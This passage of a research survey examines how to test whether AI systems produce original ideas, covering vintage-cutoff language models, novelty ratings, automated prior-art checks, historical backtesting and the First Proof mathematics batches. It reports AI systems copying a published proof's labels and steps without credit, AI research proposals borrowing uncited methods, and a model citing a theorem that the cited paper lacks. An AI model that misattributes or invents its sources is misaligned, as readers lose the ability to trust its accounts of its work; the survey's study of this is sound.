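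**Later additions to old books.** A book printed in 1890 may enter the corpus in a modern edition with a new introduction and footnotes. talkie's developers filtered out documents that contained too many anachronistic phrases, but a footnote in a long book could easily add too few such phrases for the document to be removed. Libraries and scanning companies also add text. Luo and colleagues report that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 wrote "Digitized by Google".

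Every page of old text has to be transcribed from an image. Conventional scanning software makes so many errors that models trained on its output reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 68%. Modern vision models transcribe more accurately, but talkie's developers found that the models sometimes insert modern facts, so the developers are building their own transcription system for historical text.

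**Modern judges.** For post-training, talkie's developers first used question-and-answer pairs drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's replies and trained it towards the preferred ones, which raised its average rating from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this process, so the judge had clearly introduced modern habits. If the replies had been about light or gravity, a judge trained on modern physics might have introduced some of that physics too.

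TypewriterLM's developers tried to prevent this by allowing replies to contain only words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions, and people checked them for modern knowledge. The team then trained its own 1913 model to write more questions and kept 287,860 question-reply pairs. A modern model still selected the pairs, but it had much less control over the replies' content.

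This also matters for Machina Mirabilis, which is very probably the same system as the GPT-1900 model in the table, also Hla's. Luo and colleagues say that GPT-1900's instruction tuning used answers written freely by modern language models. The idea about pulses of light could therefore have come from a modern model, from 1890s physics or from the system's own reasoning. Giving the same prompts to the version from before instruction tuning would help to distinguish these sources.

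People who know the answer write the prompts and choose which facts to mention, as they do with disguised versions of known findings. In the 1840s, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. They later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but that planet did not exist, and general relativity was the real explanation. In 1911 the two cases looked alike. If a prompt stresses Mercury and suggests that a new theory of gravity is needed, its writer has already made one of the hardest judgements for the model.

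Even experimental results can be hints. Philipp Lenard reported in 1902 that brighter light frees more electrons from a metal without making them faster. This is strong evidence for light quanta, and no text from before 1900 contained it. The Einstein test allows experts to supply such a result if the experiment was possible in the period, but the system must request it without prompting.

### Weak evidence in both directions

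The failures so far are poor evidence that language models can't make such discoveries. GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder school science questions, and a person who did that badly would be unlikely to discover relativity, whatever their capacity for original thought. The questions are in modern English, which puts vintage models at a disadvantage, but the effect of style seems modest. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test in old-fashioned prose, GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36%.

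The training text was also badly suited to the task. Royal Society papers, the main dedicated scientific source in TypewriterLM's corpus, made up 0.13% of it, although the library books included more science. Most of the corpus dates from 1800 to 1900, so it contains relatively little about the problems physicists were discussing just before the cutoff. TypewriterLM's corpus is in English, as is nearly all of talkie's. Einstein published in German, so a model trained on English text up to 1911 would know some of his most important work only from summaries, if at all.

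A success would also be hard to interpret, because great discoveries often build on ideas already in circulation, and several people sometimes reach them at about the same time. A few months before Turing's 1936 paper, Alonzo Church published a result equivalent to its central one, using a different method. Paul Cornu got a crude helicopter briefly off the ground in 1907, so a model trained on text up to 1930 that proposed a helicopter would be describing something that already existed. Sikorsky's contribution was in the engineering, so a test would have to require the model to work that out.

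Reaching an idea that was already being discussed would still be valuable, since much of science works this way. But it would be weak evidence that a model could produce an idea with nothing closely similar in its corpus, so the researchers would have to search the corpus for each part of the answer, using the terms of the time.

### What an informative run would need

A useful minimum size for the vintage model is one at which its modern twin can do the physics. The twin was trained on text about light quanta, so researchers could ask it to explain the photoelectric effect and calculate an electron's energy in a new case. If the twin can't do this, the vintage model's failure isn't evidence about originality, because a model of that size can't handle the theory even after training on it. If the twin succeeds and the vintage model fails, the missing text is a much more likely explanation.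 Researchers can already make this comparison with talkie and its twin, though both are probably too small for general relativity.

Training the same model with several cutoffs would be better still. For special relativity, the researchers might train four models, with cutoffs in 1890, 1900, early 1905 and 1906, the last of which would include Einstein's paper. If only the fourth model succeeds, it probably needed the paper. If the third also succeeds and the first two fail, the researchers can look for what appeared between 1900 and early 1905 that made the difference. Luo and colleagues mention an existing model family, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, but with only 4 billion parameters, it is better suited to testing the method than to answering the question.

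The corpus would need accurate transcriptions, German and French journals, and far more science. It should also be public, so that researchers could search it for a model's successful answer, delete the most similar passages and retrain the model to see whether it still reaches that answer, which they can't do with a secret corpus. They would have to check the later volumes of every journal by hand, since the most useful sources are likely to contain the most damaging leaks.

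The researchers could keep hindsight out of the prompts by copying problems word for word from scientists' own lists. In a 1900 lecture, for example, Lord Kelvin described two "clouds" over physics. One was the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, which special relativity later explained, and the other was a puzzle about heat that led towards quantum theory. The prompts should also include problems that were solved without new physics, such as the orbit of Uranus, to penalize models that always propose a revolutionary theory.

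A single famous discovery would also be too small a sample. A fairer test would use dozens of discoveries, fix the number of attempts in advance and have experts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The experts should give partial credit for a good theory that turned out to be wrong, and check that a proposed law holds across different cases. In July 2026 the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. 张 reports that the model learned something about the orbits but produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

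## Can judges tell whether a research idea is new?

A disguised problem or an Einstein test starts from a discovery that somebody has already made, so the testers know the answer. A fresh research proposal has no answer to compare it with. Mathematicians can at least check a proof, but in most fields people or models simply read the proposal and decide whether it is new. Suppose a model proposes finding leaks in water pipes from the vibrations of passing buses. There are three ways to judge it:

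- **Rating.** Experts read the proposal and score its novelty, relying mostly on what they remember of their field.
- **Prior-art search.** A person or a program searches papers, patents and other records for earlier versions of the idea, then gives a verdict.
- **Waiting.** Researchers put the proposal on file and see whether anyone else later publishes it. To avoid the wait, they can have a system generate ideas from papers published before 2021, say, and compare these with papers published since.

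None of these methods uses the model's training corpus. An expert may give a high novelty score to an idea the model copied from an obscure thesis, and a search may turn up a similar paper that the model never saw.

### Expert ratings

The best-known rating experiment is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). Forty-nine language-technology researchers each wrote one proposal for a new way of prompting language models, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Another model put all the proposals into one style, and 79 reviewers scored them without knowing where they came from. The agent's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference was not statistically significant.

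The agent and the researchers chose their ideas differently. The agent wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and entered the winners of a tournament among them. Most of the researchers thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The study therefore compares the best of a large batch of AI ideas with roughly typical human ones.

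The reviewers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Si and colleagues used half the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarter of the ideas, and the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 66% and 72% for reviews of finished papers at two machine-learning conferences. An average over dozens of ideas can still show a real difference, but the score of any single idea is very unreliable.

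In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas, assigned at random, and reviewers scored the finished work. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the human ideas finally scored higher on many measures. The fall in novelty is odd because running an experiment does not change what other people had already published. Perhaps the details made similarities to known methods easier to see, or perhaps reviewers gave projects with poor results lower scores on everything. Under either explanation, the ratings of the original proposals were a poor guide to how new the ideas were.

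*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, in which 5,259 scientists provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings of hypotheses that 26 models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The scientists rated a hypothesis as less novel the more closely it resembled their own. That is reasonable if the aim is to find new research projects, but a model that had reached a scientist's idea independently would get a low score even though the idea was new to the model.

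### Borrowing that reviewers missed

Reviewers asked how novel an idea is may not look very hard for its source. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume that the ideas were plagiarized and to search for the originals. The experts examined 50 AI-written documents: 36 new proposals made with Si and colleagues' code, four of Si and colleagues' published sample proposals, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system. They gave a 5 if the method matched one or two earlier papers step for step, and a 4 if much of it came from two or three earlier papers.

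Gupta and Pruthi then asked those earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. Twelve documents (24%) had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. The figure was 36% when it included claims that nobody could confirm, often because the authors were unreachable. Five of the 12 were among the 14 samples that the systems' developers had chosen to show the public.

One of these samples proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". The experts matched each part of the method to a paper published the year before, which had called the same object a weighted adjacency matrix. That paper's authors confirmed the match. According to Gupta and Pruthi, the reviewers in the original rating study had not noticed the overlap.

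All 50 documents were AI-written, so the study can't show that models borrow more than people do. Experts told to find plagiarism may also see too much of it, and in four cases the source's authors lowered the score by two points or more. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources.

Some of the borrowed methods may have come from the prompt rather than from the model's training. Si and colleagues' agent searches for related papers and puts the titles and abstracts of ten into the prompt before it asks for ideas.

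### Automated checks and their two kinds of error

Many systems that generate research ideas include an automatic prior-art search, and the proposals with the worst borrowing had passed such a search. To see why, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. When a model was shown both the copy and the original, it recognised the match about 89% of the time. When it had to find the original through a search engine for academic papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-4o 69%. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar each detected none of the 36 copies they were given. The models were fairly good at comparing two papers, so most failures came from not finding the original.

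A check can also reject ideas that are new. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* measured both errors. Its researchers turned 95 recent machine-learning papers into 380 disguised proposals. For each proposal, they gave each check a list of up to 20 earlier papers, once with the original on it and once without. They also collected 400 AI-written ideas with no match in the earlier literature but at least one contribution that appeared in later papers. A good check should reject a disguised proposal when the original is on the list and accept everything else. The table gives the results for four existing checks that have their own pass-or-fail rule and for ClaimNov, which the researchers built.

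| Check | Copies rejected, original listed (of 380) | Copies rejected, original removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| The AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Si and colleagues' check caught every copy, but only because it rejected nearly everything. In its original setting, it had rejected about 1% of proposals. The later test used a newer judge model and a list of papers chosen for their similarity to the proposal, which apparently made the check much stricter. AutoResearchClaw's check compares wording, so it missed most of the paraphrases.

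ClaimNov splits a proposal into a few claims, finds the closest earlier claims and gives a judge model the whole list. When the researchers made it fail any proposal with one central claim already in the literature, it rejected 57% of the ideas that were later published. Most good research contains something old, so a novelty check has to allow for that. In another test, the researchers inserted one known contribution into each of 100 new proposals. ClaimNov accepted 91 of them and CoI-Agent accepted 76, though ClaimNov identified the source of the known contribution in only 25.

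The checks' error rates would probably be higher in ordinary use. The original was always on a short list, so the test mostly left out the step at which Gupta and Pruthi's detectors failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote both the disguises and the new ideas, and then judged them itself.

Searching can even make a judge less reliable if some ideas are easier to search for than others. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared two developments of each of 26 early research ideas, the version the human authors went on to carry out and a model's quick, untested rewrite. A judge model that read only the two texts rated the authors' version more novel in 19 pairs and the rewrite more novel in 3. A second judge, which had to look up earlier work for each claim, favoured the authors' version by only 13 to 9. Each judge gave inconsistent verdicts on the remaining four pairs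 when the order of the texts was reversed.

Both results favour the human authors, but 13 to 9 is close enough to even that chance could explain it. Li and Chen traced the shift to how specific the claims were. The human authors' claims were precise and in a busy field, so the search found similar work. Several of the rewrites' claims were too general to match anything, and the judge accepted them. The experiment suggests that a vague proposal has an advantage in a prior-art search, but it doesn't show that the first judge was right, because nobody knows which version of each idea was newer. Li and Chen recommend marking a claim as unsupported when the search finds no match.

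Without a search, language models do badly at predicting what experts will find novel. In Bao and colleagues' survey, the correlation between models' and scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35, because the models gave nearly everything a fairly good score. The models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 6.67 to 4.36 out of 9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bao and colleagues had no expert ratings that supported this preference. On pairs of hypotheses that scientists had rated differently, n-gram novelty and semantic distance did about as well as guessing.

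Training on the scientists' ratings helped. The resulting model picked the hypothesis that the scientist found more novel in 69% of biology pairs and 64% of social-science pairs. For comparison, independent conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time. But the model learned to predict the scientists' opinions, so it presumably learned their blind spots too.

### Scoring ideas against later papers

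Historical backtesting replaces opinions about an idea with a record of what researchers did next. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, sets out the procedure and tries it on the atmospheres of planets around other stars:

1. Choose a cutoff, here the end of 2020, and collect the earlier papers (2,512 of them).
2. Have a system generate questions from those papers alone, then freeze the wording.
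3. Collect later papers separately (1,891 from 2021 to 2026) and retrieve the eight closest to each question.
4. Have a judge decide whether those papers answered the question, made progress on it, asked it independently or ignored it, and whether they refuted its premise.

A system that looks for disagreements between papers supplied ten questions. Later papers answered two, made progress on seven and independently posed the remaining one. A 2017 study had found surprisingly little water on the planet HD 209458 b, and the most striking question was whether that low figure was real or a product of the analysis. By 2025, three other analyses had found that it was not real. However, the system's original wording assumed the low figure was real. According to Mao's published log of edits, a person who could have known the later results reworded the question before the freeze.

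Mao then used a larger collection of papers to score much larger sets of questions from simpler methods. On this collection, the original ten questions did slightly worse, with later research taking up eight of them.

| Source of the questions | Questions | Taken up by later papers | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template applied to random papers | 125 | 73% | 11% | 0% |
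| Language model asked for valuable open questions | 125 | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Fixed template applied to pairs of conflicting papers | 125 | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| The same kind of pairs, worded by a language model | 125 | 74% | 39% | 13% |

A template filled in from random papers produced questions that later research took up 73% of the time. A program can therefore do well on this test without forming any new concept, so a high score doesn't show that its ideas are original. The third method also uses no language model. It finds two papers that disagree, for example about whether a planet's atmosphere contains water, and inserts the details into a standard sentence. Later papers answered more of its questions than of those from a language model asked directly, although the difference could be due to chance.

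The labels are also unreliable. Two people who independently labelled 90 questions agreed at only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two recent language models reached 0.60 with each other, but neither agreed with the professional annotators much better than the other person did. Mao therefore trusts comparisons between methods under a single judge, but not the absolute percentages.

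Memory is also a problem, because a language model asked to write questions as if it were 2020 may have been trained on text about what happened next. Mao has frozen 200 questions from August 2026, to be scored on papers from 2027 to 2030, which no current model can have been trained on.

Choi (2026) reduced the problem in *ShadowMiner v1* by using a very recent cutoff. ShadowMiner scans AI papers for gaps, such as a method nobody has tried on a common dataset, and has a language model propose hypotheses to fill them. The model came out in December 2025, and Choi counted only matches with papers dated after 1 January 2026. According to a judge model, 40 of the 103 hypotheses had appeared in a later paper within about nine months.

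The figure of 40 is probably too high. One of the matching papers predates the cutoff. The recorded date reliably showed when the paper first became public for only 27 of the 40, so some of the others may have been available earlier. Choi also gave the 40 matches to a second judge model, which accepted only 18. But the search could have missed some matches, because it considered only five papers per hypothesis.

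ShadowMiner had also checked its own hypotheses for novelty before Choi looked at the later papers. Of the 21 it labelled as already existing, 12 (57%) appeared in later papers, compared with 24 of the 71 it labelled new (34%). Choi left out 11 others because their labels were unclear or affected by a dating error. If the hypotheses were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time, but hypotheses on the same topic tend to have the same outcome, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. One of the models that assigned the labels may also have been trained on some of the later papers. Still, the direction of the gap makes sense, because a field that has already published something close to an idea is likely to publish more of the same.

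### Why later papers favour predictable ideas

A simple calculation shows why backtesting would favour predictable ideas even with perfect judges. Suppose that other researchers would independently reach an idea r times a year on average, at random moments. The chance that at least one of them publishes it within t years is

1 − e^(−rt)

| How often others would reach the idea | Chance of a match within nine months | Chance within five years |
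|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | 78% | over 99.9% |
| Once in 5 years | 14% | 63% |
| Once in 50 years | 1.5% | 10% |

A system that proposed only obvious next steps would score 78% over nine months, while one that proposed only ideas 50 years ahead of the field would score 1.5%, even if all of them were correct. Biologists largely ignored Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity from their publication in 1866 until 1900, so a backtest with a 30-year window would have counted them as a failure.

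Very original ideas are also harder to match to later work, because people who reach the same concept may use different terms for it and the search may miss the match.

Giving extra credit for refuted premises helps a little, because questions that are safe next steps seldom cast doubt on something the field believed. But other researchers still have to be interested enough to run the test, and they may need an instrument that does not exist yet. Mao also proposes measuring how many years a system was ahead of the field, which would favour ideas that others reached late, but has not yet been able to calculate this.

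The same bias affects the test of automated novelty checks, whose examples of new ideas were ideas that later appeared in print. Those ideas started from recent conference papers and were matched to papers that cited those conference papers within months, so many were probably natural next steps. ClaimNov wrongly rejected only 1.5% of them, but nobody has measured how often it would reject ideas that researchers were not already close to having.

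## Do unpublished mathematics problems separate new arguments from borrowed ones?

Mathematicians often finish a proof months before they publish it. Until then, the proof is very unlikely to be in a model's training data, but experts can compare the model's attempt with it. First Proof, a project organised by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems whose proofs are unpublished. In 2026 it ran three batches of ten problems each.

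Even when a problem's proof is unpublished, a model's training data may include a proof of a similar theorem or an earlier paper by the same author. The model's solution could therefore be adapted from a published proof, though it can't have been copied from the unpublished one.

The first batch of problems, in February, was tested too informally to separate new arguments from borrowed ones. The organisers posted the problems online and gave anyone a week to try them. According to Harvard, language models together solved at least six, but some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much mathematicians had guided the models. For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited referees.

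### Choosing the problems

For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof that was at most eight pages long and had never been made public. Contributors could not discuss their problems with an AI system unless the service kept no data, and they agreed not to work for AI companies until the end of September.

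They then tried the problems on several leading models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and eliminated two. A model immediately reduced one problem to a result in the literature. For the other, a model's search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. Neither contributor had published a solution, but the literature already contained most of one. An unpublished problem may therefore not need a new argument, even if an expert believes it does.

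None of the models used for screening solved any of the final ten problems, so the batch is harder for AI systems than a random sample of such problems would be. Momus, a Princeton system tested later, ran on one of those models, so its low score is partly a result of how the organisers chose the problems.

Before the test, each contributor also wrote a statement about what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard the problem was. The contributors described different kinds of novelty. Sucharit Sarkar wrote that the novelty of Problem 7 was in the definition of the object it was about, and that the answer was fairly easy for anyone who understood the definition. For Problem 3, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov pointed to a connection they had noticed between a question in probability and a conjecture about sums of numbers.

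### Running and refereeing the systems

Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered each problem from a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and organise its work. They were ProofCouncil (from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University) and the UCLA Moonshot Harness, which both mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Momus. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help. The harnesses could download some material, such as papers, so an argument they borrowed might have come from the web rather than from training.

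A technical failure left ProofCouncil without an answer to Problem 6, so there were 39 solutions to judge. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three of 30 expert referees. The referees gave most weight to correctness, but they also considered whether a solution contained new ideas or only standard techniques. The editors then rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected.

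The first two verdicts count as passes. A correct and comprehensible solution would get minor revisions at worst, however bad its citations, so an unacknowledged adaptation of an existing argument could still pass. The evidence about novelty is in the referees' comments.

### Seven solved problems

ProofCouncil passed on six problems, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT on five each, and Momus on one. Together they solved seven of the ten.

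| Problem | Systems that passed | How the passing solutions relate to other work |
|---|---|---|
| 1, computability | 3 | One used ideas very similar to the contributors'. The other two resembled published arguments that they didn't cite. |
| 2, geometry | 3 | All followed the contributor's earlier published proof. |
| 3, probability | 1 | It missed the contributors' main idea but settled some cases that appear to be new. |
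| 5, random equations | 1 | It took a different route from the contributors, and the referees judged it novel. |
| 6, lattices | 2 | At least one followed the contributors' general strategy. |
| 7, topology | 4 | All found counterexamples, as the contributor had. One proved a stronger result than the others. |
| 9, algebraic combinatorics | 3 | Each gave a different formula from the contributors and from the other systems. |

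Abouzaid and colleagues name Problems 3, 5 and 9 as the ones where systems produced novel arguments. They observe that systems tended to do best when a problem resembled something in the literature. But resemblance was not always enough. The human proof for Problem 10 adapted an argument about groups to von Neumann algebras, which are much more intricate. Two systems had a workable strategy, but neither proved the central technical steps.

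In Problem 3, a system came close to a known idea without recognising it. Suppose several weights add up to 1 and each counts with probability p, independently of the others. The problem is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the counted weights total at least p with probability at least p. This probability bound fails for two weights of one half and p = 0.6, because both must count, which happens only 36% of the time. Milojević and Sudakov connected the question to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which concerns how many small subsets of a list of numbers have a nonnegative sum. They then used a known partial result on the conjecture to prove the bound for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

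ProofCouncil reduced the question to a condition about colourings that, after a trivial rescaling, is an instance of the same conjecture. It missed this connection, so it could not use the known result. It still proved the inequality for p = 2/k for every whole number k from 6 upwards, and the referees thought this family was new. Neither proof covers all values of p up to one third, the range where the inequality might hold.

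No system solved Problem 4. ProofCouncil's attempt contained some of the ideas in Larry Guth's proof, "but not the most novel idea", according to one referee. On both problems, the best AI attempt missed the step that the contributors considered most original. Two cases are too few to establish a general weakness, and on Problem 3 the system found something else of value.

### A published proof in translation

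A Möbius band is a strip of paper with a half twist and its ends glued together. In 1977 Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver conjectured that if the strip is one centimetre wide, it must be more than √3 (about 1.73) centimetres long. Richard Schwartz proved this in a paper published in 2025.

Problem 2 is a variant that Schwartz wrote for the test. It replaces the paper with flat triangles. When the strip is placed in space, each triangle's edge along the border gets shorter and its other two edges get longer. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit. Schwartz's theorem does not apply directly, because it assumes that the paper doesn't stretch.

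Schwartz said a system could succeed either by finding its own proof or by recognising that the earlier paper was relevant, understanding it and translating its argument to the new kind of map. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew the paper could do the translation fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. A correct solution unlike the published one would leave Schwartz "wildly impressed".

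All three successful systems translated Schwartz's published proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of it line by line and kept its terms, such as "T-patterns" and "bends", and its labels B, T, D and H, but did not cite it. The UCLA harness also kept the labels, and cited two older authors on Möbius bands but not Schwartz. ChatGPT cited the paper, but only as background for the second half of its solution, although it followed Schwartz closely in the first half. Abouzaid and colleagues say that such a solution would have been flagged for plagiarism if a person had written it.

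The labels are much stronger evidence of borrowing than the shared strategy. Two mathematicians might independently find the same steps, because a problem may have few workable solutions, but the geometry does not require those four letters. The labels do not show whether a system remembered the paper or downloaded it during the test, but the organisers published the systems' logs, so researchers could look for a download.

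Adapting the proof still took mathematical work. Momus tried to apply Schwartz's theorem unchanged, and the referees rejected its solution because the new maps stretch the triangles. ProofCouncil's solution adapted the proof without crediting it. The second half of the problem required bands with proportions arbitrarily close to √3, and the same solution built them from six triangles in a way that surprised the referees.

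On Problem 4, ChatGPT cited one of Guth's papers for a theorem that would have settled the question, but the paper contains no such theorem. So a model's own references are poor evidence of where its argument came from.

### A different route through Problem 5

Problem 5 concerns a string with fixed ends that random noise shakes at every point. Wherever the string's height is zero, it also gets an upward push. If u is the height at position x and time t, the equation is

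∂u/∂t = ½ ∂²u/∂x² + δ₀(u) + noise

The first term on the right straightens the string. The second, δ₀(u), is the push, which is infinitely strong but acts only at height zero. An invariant measure is a probability distribution over the string's possible shapes that doesn't change as the string moves. The problem was to decide whether the string can have more than one invariant measure. It can't, and Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti took four to five weeks to prove it.

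In their statement, which Mattingly wrote, the three mathematicians explained why several classical methods seemed unsuitable. One uses Girsanov's theorem, which describes how the probabilities of random paths change when something pushes the paths in a particular direction. The push at height zero appeared too irregular for this method. The mathematicians instead used newer methods that compare solutions as time goes to infinity.

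ProofCouncil found a way to use Girsanov's theorem after all:

1. It divided time into carefully chosen short intervals and used the stochastic sewing lemma, a tool for adding up many small random contributions, to bound the effect of the push.
2. With that bound, it used Girsanov's theorem to compare the string with one that has no push. Any set of shapes with zero probability in the long-run distribution of the simpler string also has zero probability for the string with the push.
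3. From this it deduced by a classical argument that there is at most one invariant measure.

All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless and described it as correct and novel. Its comparison holds after a finite time, which is stronger than the corresponding step in the human proof. The contributors also used the sewing lemma, but in a different way.

The other systems failed on this problem. ChatGPT's proof relied on a cited result as if it held everywhere, but the result holds only almost everywhere. ProofCouncil's run cost $313 and ChatGPT's cost $11, so the extra calls may explain ProofCouncil's success, although one run of each isn't enough to establish that.

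The sewing lemma, Girsanov's theorem and the final argument all existed before the problem. In Boden's terms, the solution looks like a new combination, but one that took more than putting published results side by side. The estimate in the first step needed its own proof, and specialists had named Girsanov's theorem among the methods that the push seemed to rule out. These two facts are better evidence of originality than a difference from the human proof would be.

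Originality in Problem 5 is harder to establish than borrowing in Problem 2. In Problem 2, the likely source was known in advance, the borrowed labels were easy to recognise, and one of the referees was apparently Schwartz. The judgement of novelty in Problem 5 depends on three experts not knowing of an earlier version, and Gupta and Pruthi found that reviewers can miss one. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, mentions a test called PriorProof that looks for a proof's techniques in a dated collection of computer-checked mathematics, but says that the test cannot certify novelty in general.

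### The third batch

For the October batch, the organisers raised the length limit for human proofs from eight pages to 12. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, without knowing which system had written each solution. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1. A wrong proof could lose points, while a blank or openly partial answer got zero. The organisers counted a problem as solved if the referees' average was at least 0.5.

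Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, report which systems could search the web.

| System | Models | Web search | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, one call per problem | Yes | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
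| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, whose weights are public | No | 0 |

The three systems with web search solved the most problems, but this is weak evidence that searching helped, because the systems also used different models. Siege left five problems unanswered, which was sensible because the scoring penalised errors.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also ran their own harness, Ansatz, on the same problems with GPT-6 Astra and no web access. Ansatz's checker accepted its proofs for nine problems, the same nine that ProofCouncil had solved. The solutions were public by then, but GPT-6 Astra predates their release. If the proofs are correct, a system can solve most of the batch using what the model learned in training and what it works out during the run. However, the checker was a language model, and no expert has graded the proofs.

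None of the referees' three scores measures novelty, and the organisers' summary, First Proof (2026), does not identify which solutions contained new ideas. It does report that the referees found the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. An attribution score can expose the kind of borrowing seen in Problem 2, but a well-cited adaptation and a well-cited new argument could both get full marks. The published scores are therefore more informative about correctness than about where the arguments came from.

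Combining the batches' results would be misleading. The problems, the limit on proof length and most of the systems changed between June and October, and an average score replaced the editors' four verdicts. In the first batch, participants ran their own systems, and nobody verified how much people helped. Jiang, Liang and colleagues likewise advise in their survey against combining the second and third batches into one success rate.

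The headline figures also count different things. The seven problems solved in June were the combined total of four systems, whereas ProofCouncil alone solved nine in October, when the combined total was ten. First Proof says that ProofCouncil solved two more problems than before, which implies seven in June, but it solved only six then. The organisers presumably gave it credit for Problem 6, which it couldn't answer because of the technical failure. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five and GPT-6 Astra's seven are easier to compare, but with only ten problems, a difference of two could easily be chance, even if both batches were equally hard.

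### What a different proof shows about concepts

In all three batches, the task is to solve problems that people have already formulated. Abouzaid and colleagues consider new conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proofs, but say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure a system's ability to produce useful ones.

A different proof of a given statement may or may not introduce a new concept. In 1824 Niels Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. A few years later Évariste Galois reached the same conclusion by studying the symmetries among an equation's solutions. His proof introduced groups of symmetries, which also determine which individual equations can be solved with such formulas. These groups are now used throughout mathematics. To tell whether another proof introduces a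 concept like this, mathematicians have to examine the objects it defines and check whether they help with other problems.

By that standard, the second batch provides good evidence of new methods but not of new concepts. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 combines known tools and adds an estimate that might help with related equations, but the referees mention no new kind of object in their published comments. The formulas for Problem 9 come closer to new concepts because the systems had to construct objects counted by certain algebraic coefficients. They built these objects from familiar parts, such as permutations and ordered partitions of a set. The referees found ProofCouncil's version simpler than the human one but more contrived.

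The format also leaves little room for larger inventions, such as a framework that takes months to develop and proves useful only years later. The organisers chose problems with short human proofs, gave each system one day to solve ten of them and, in the second batch, limited each answer to 12 pages.

Problem 7 shows why it is hard to test for new concepts this way. All four systems solved it, but the novel part was the definition, which Sarkar had included in the question. A test of whether a system could invent the definition would have to leave it out, and then the referees would have no single correct answer to grade against.

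## How new are the ideas in AI proofs of open problems?

A model can't have memorised the proof of an open problem, because nobody had written one, but it may have seen parts of the proof in its training data. A proof of a famous conjecture may run to 200 pages, most of them built from existing mathematics, and depend on a single unfamiliar step. Researchers therefore look for the origin of each part. By late 2026 AI systems had settled enough open problems for researchers to study many proofs this way. Many of these proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so the remaining uncertainty is where the ideas came from.

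### Two counterexamples

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with carefully chosen spacing has many such pairs. With a spacing of 1/5, a point away from the edge is one unit from 12 others, four along the axes and eight more because 3² + 4² = 5². Finer grids can give each point more such neighbours, but the number grows very slowly, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

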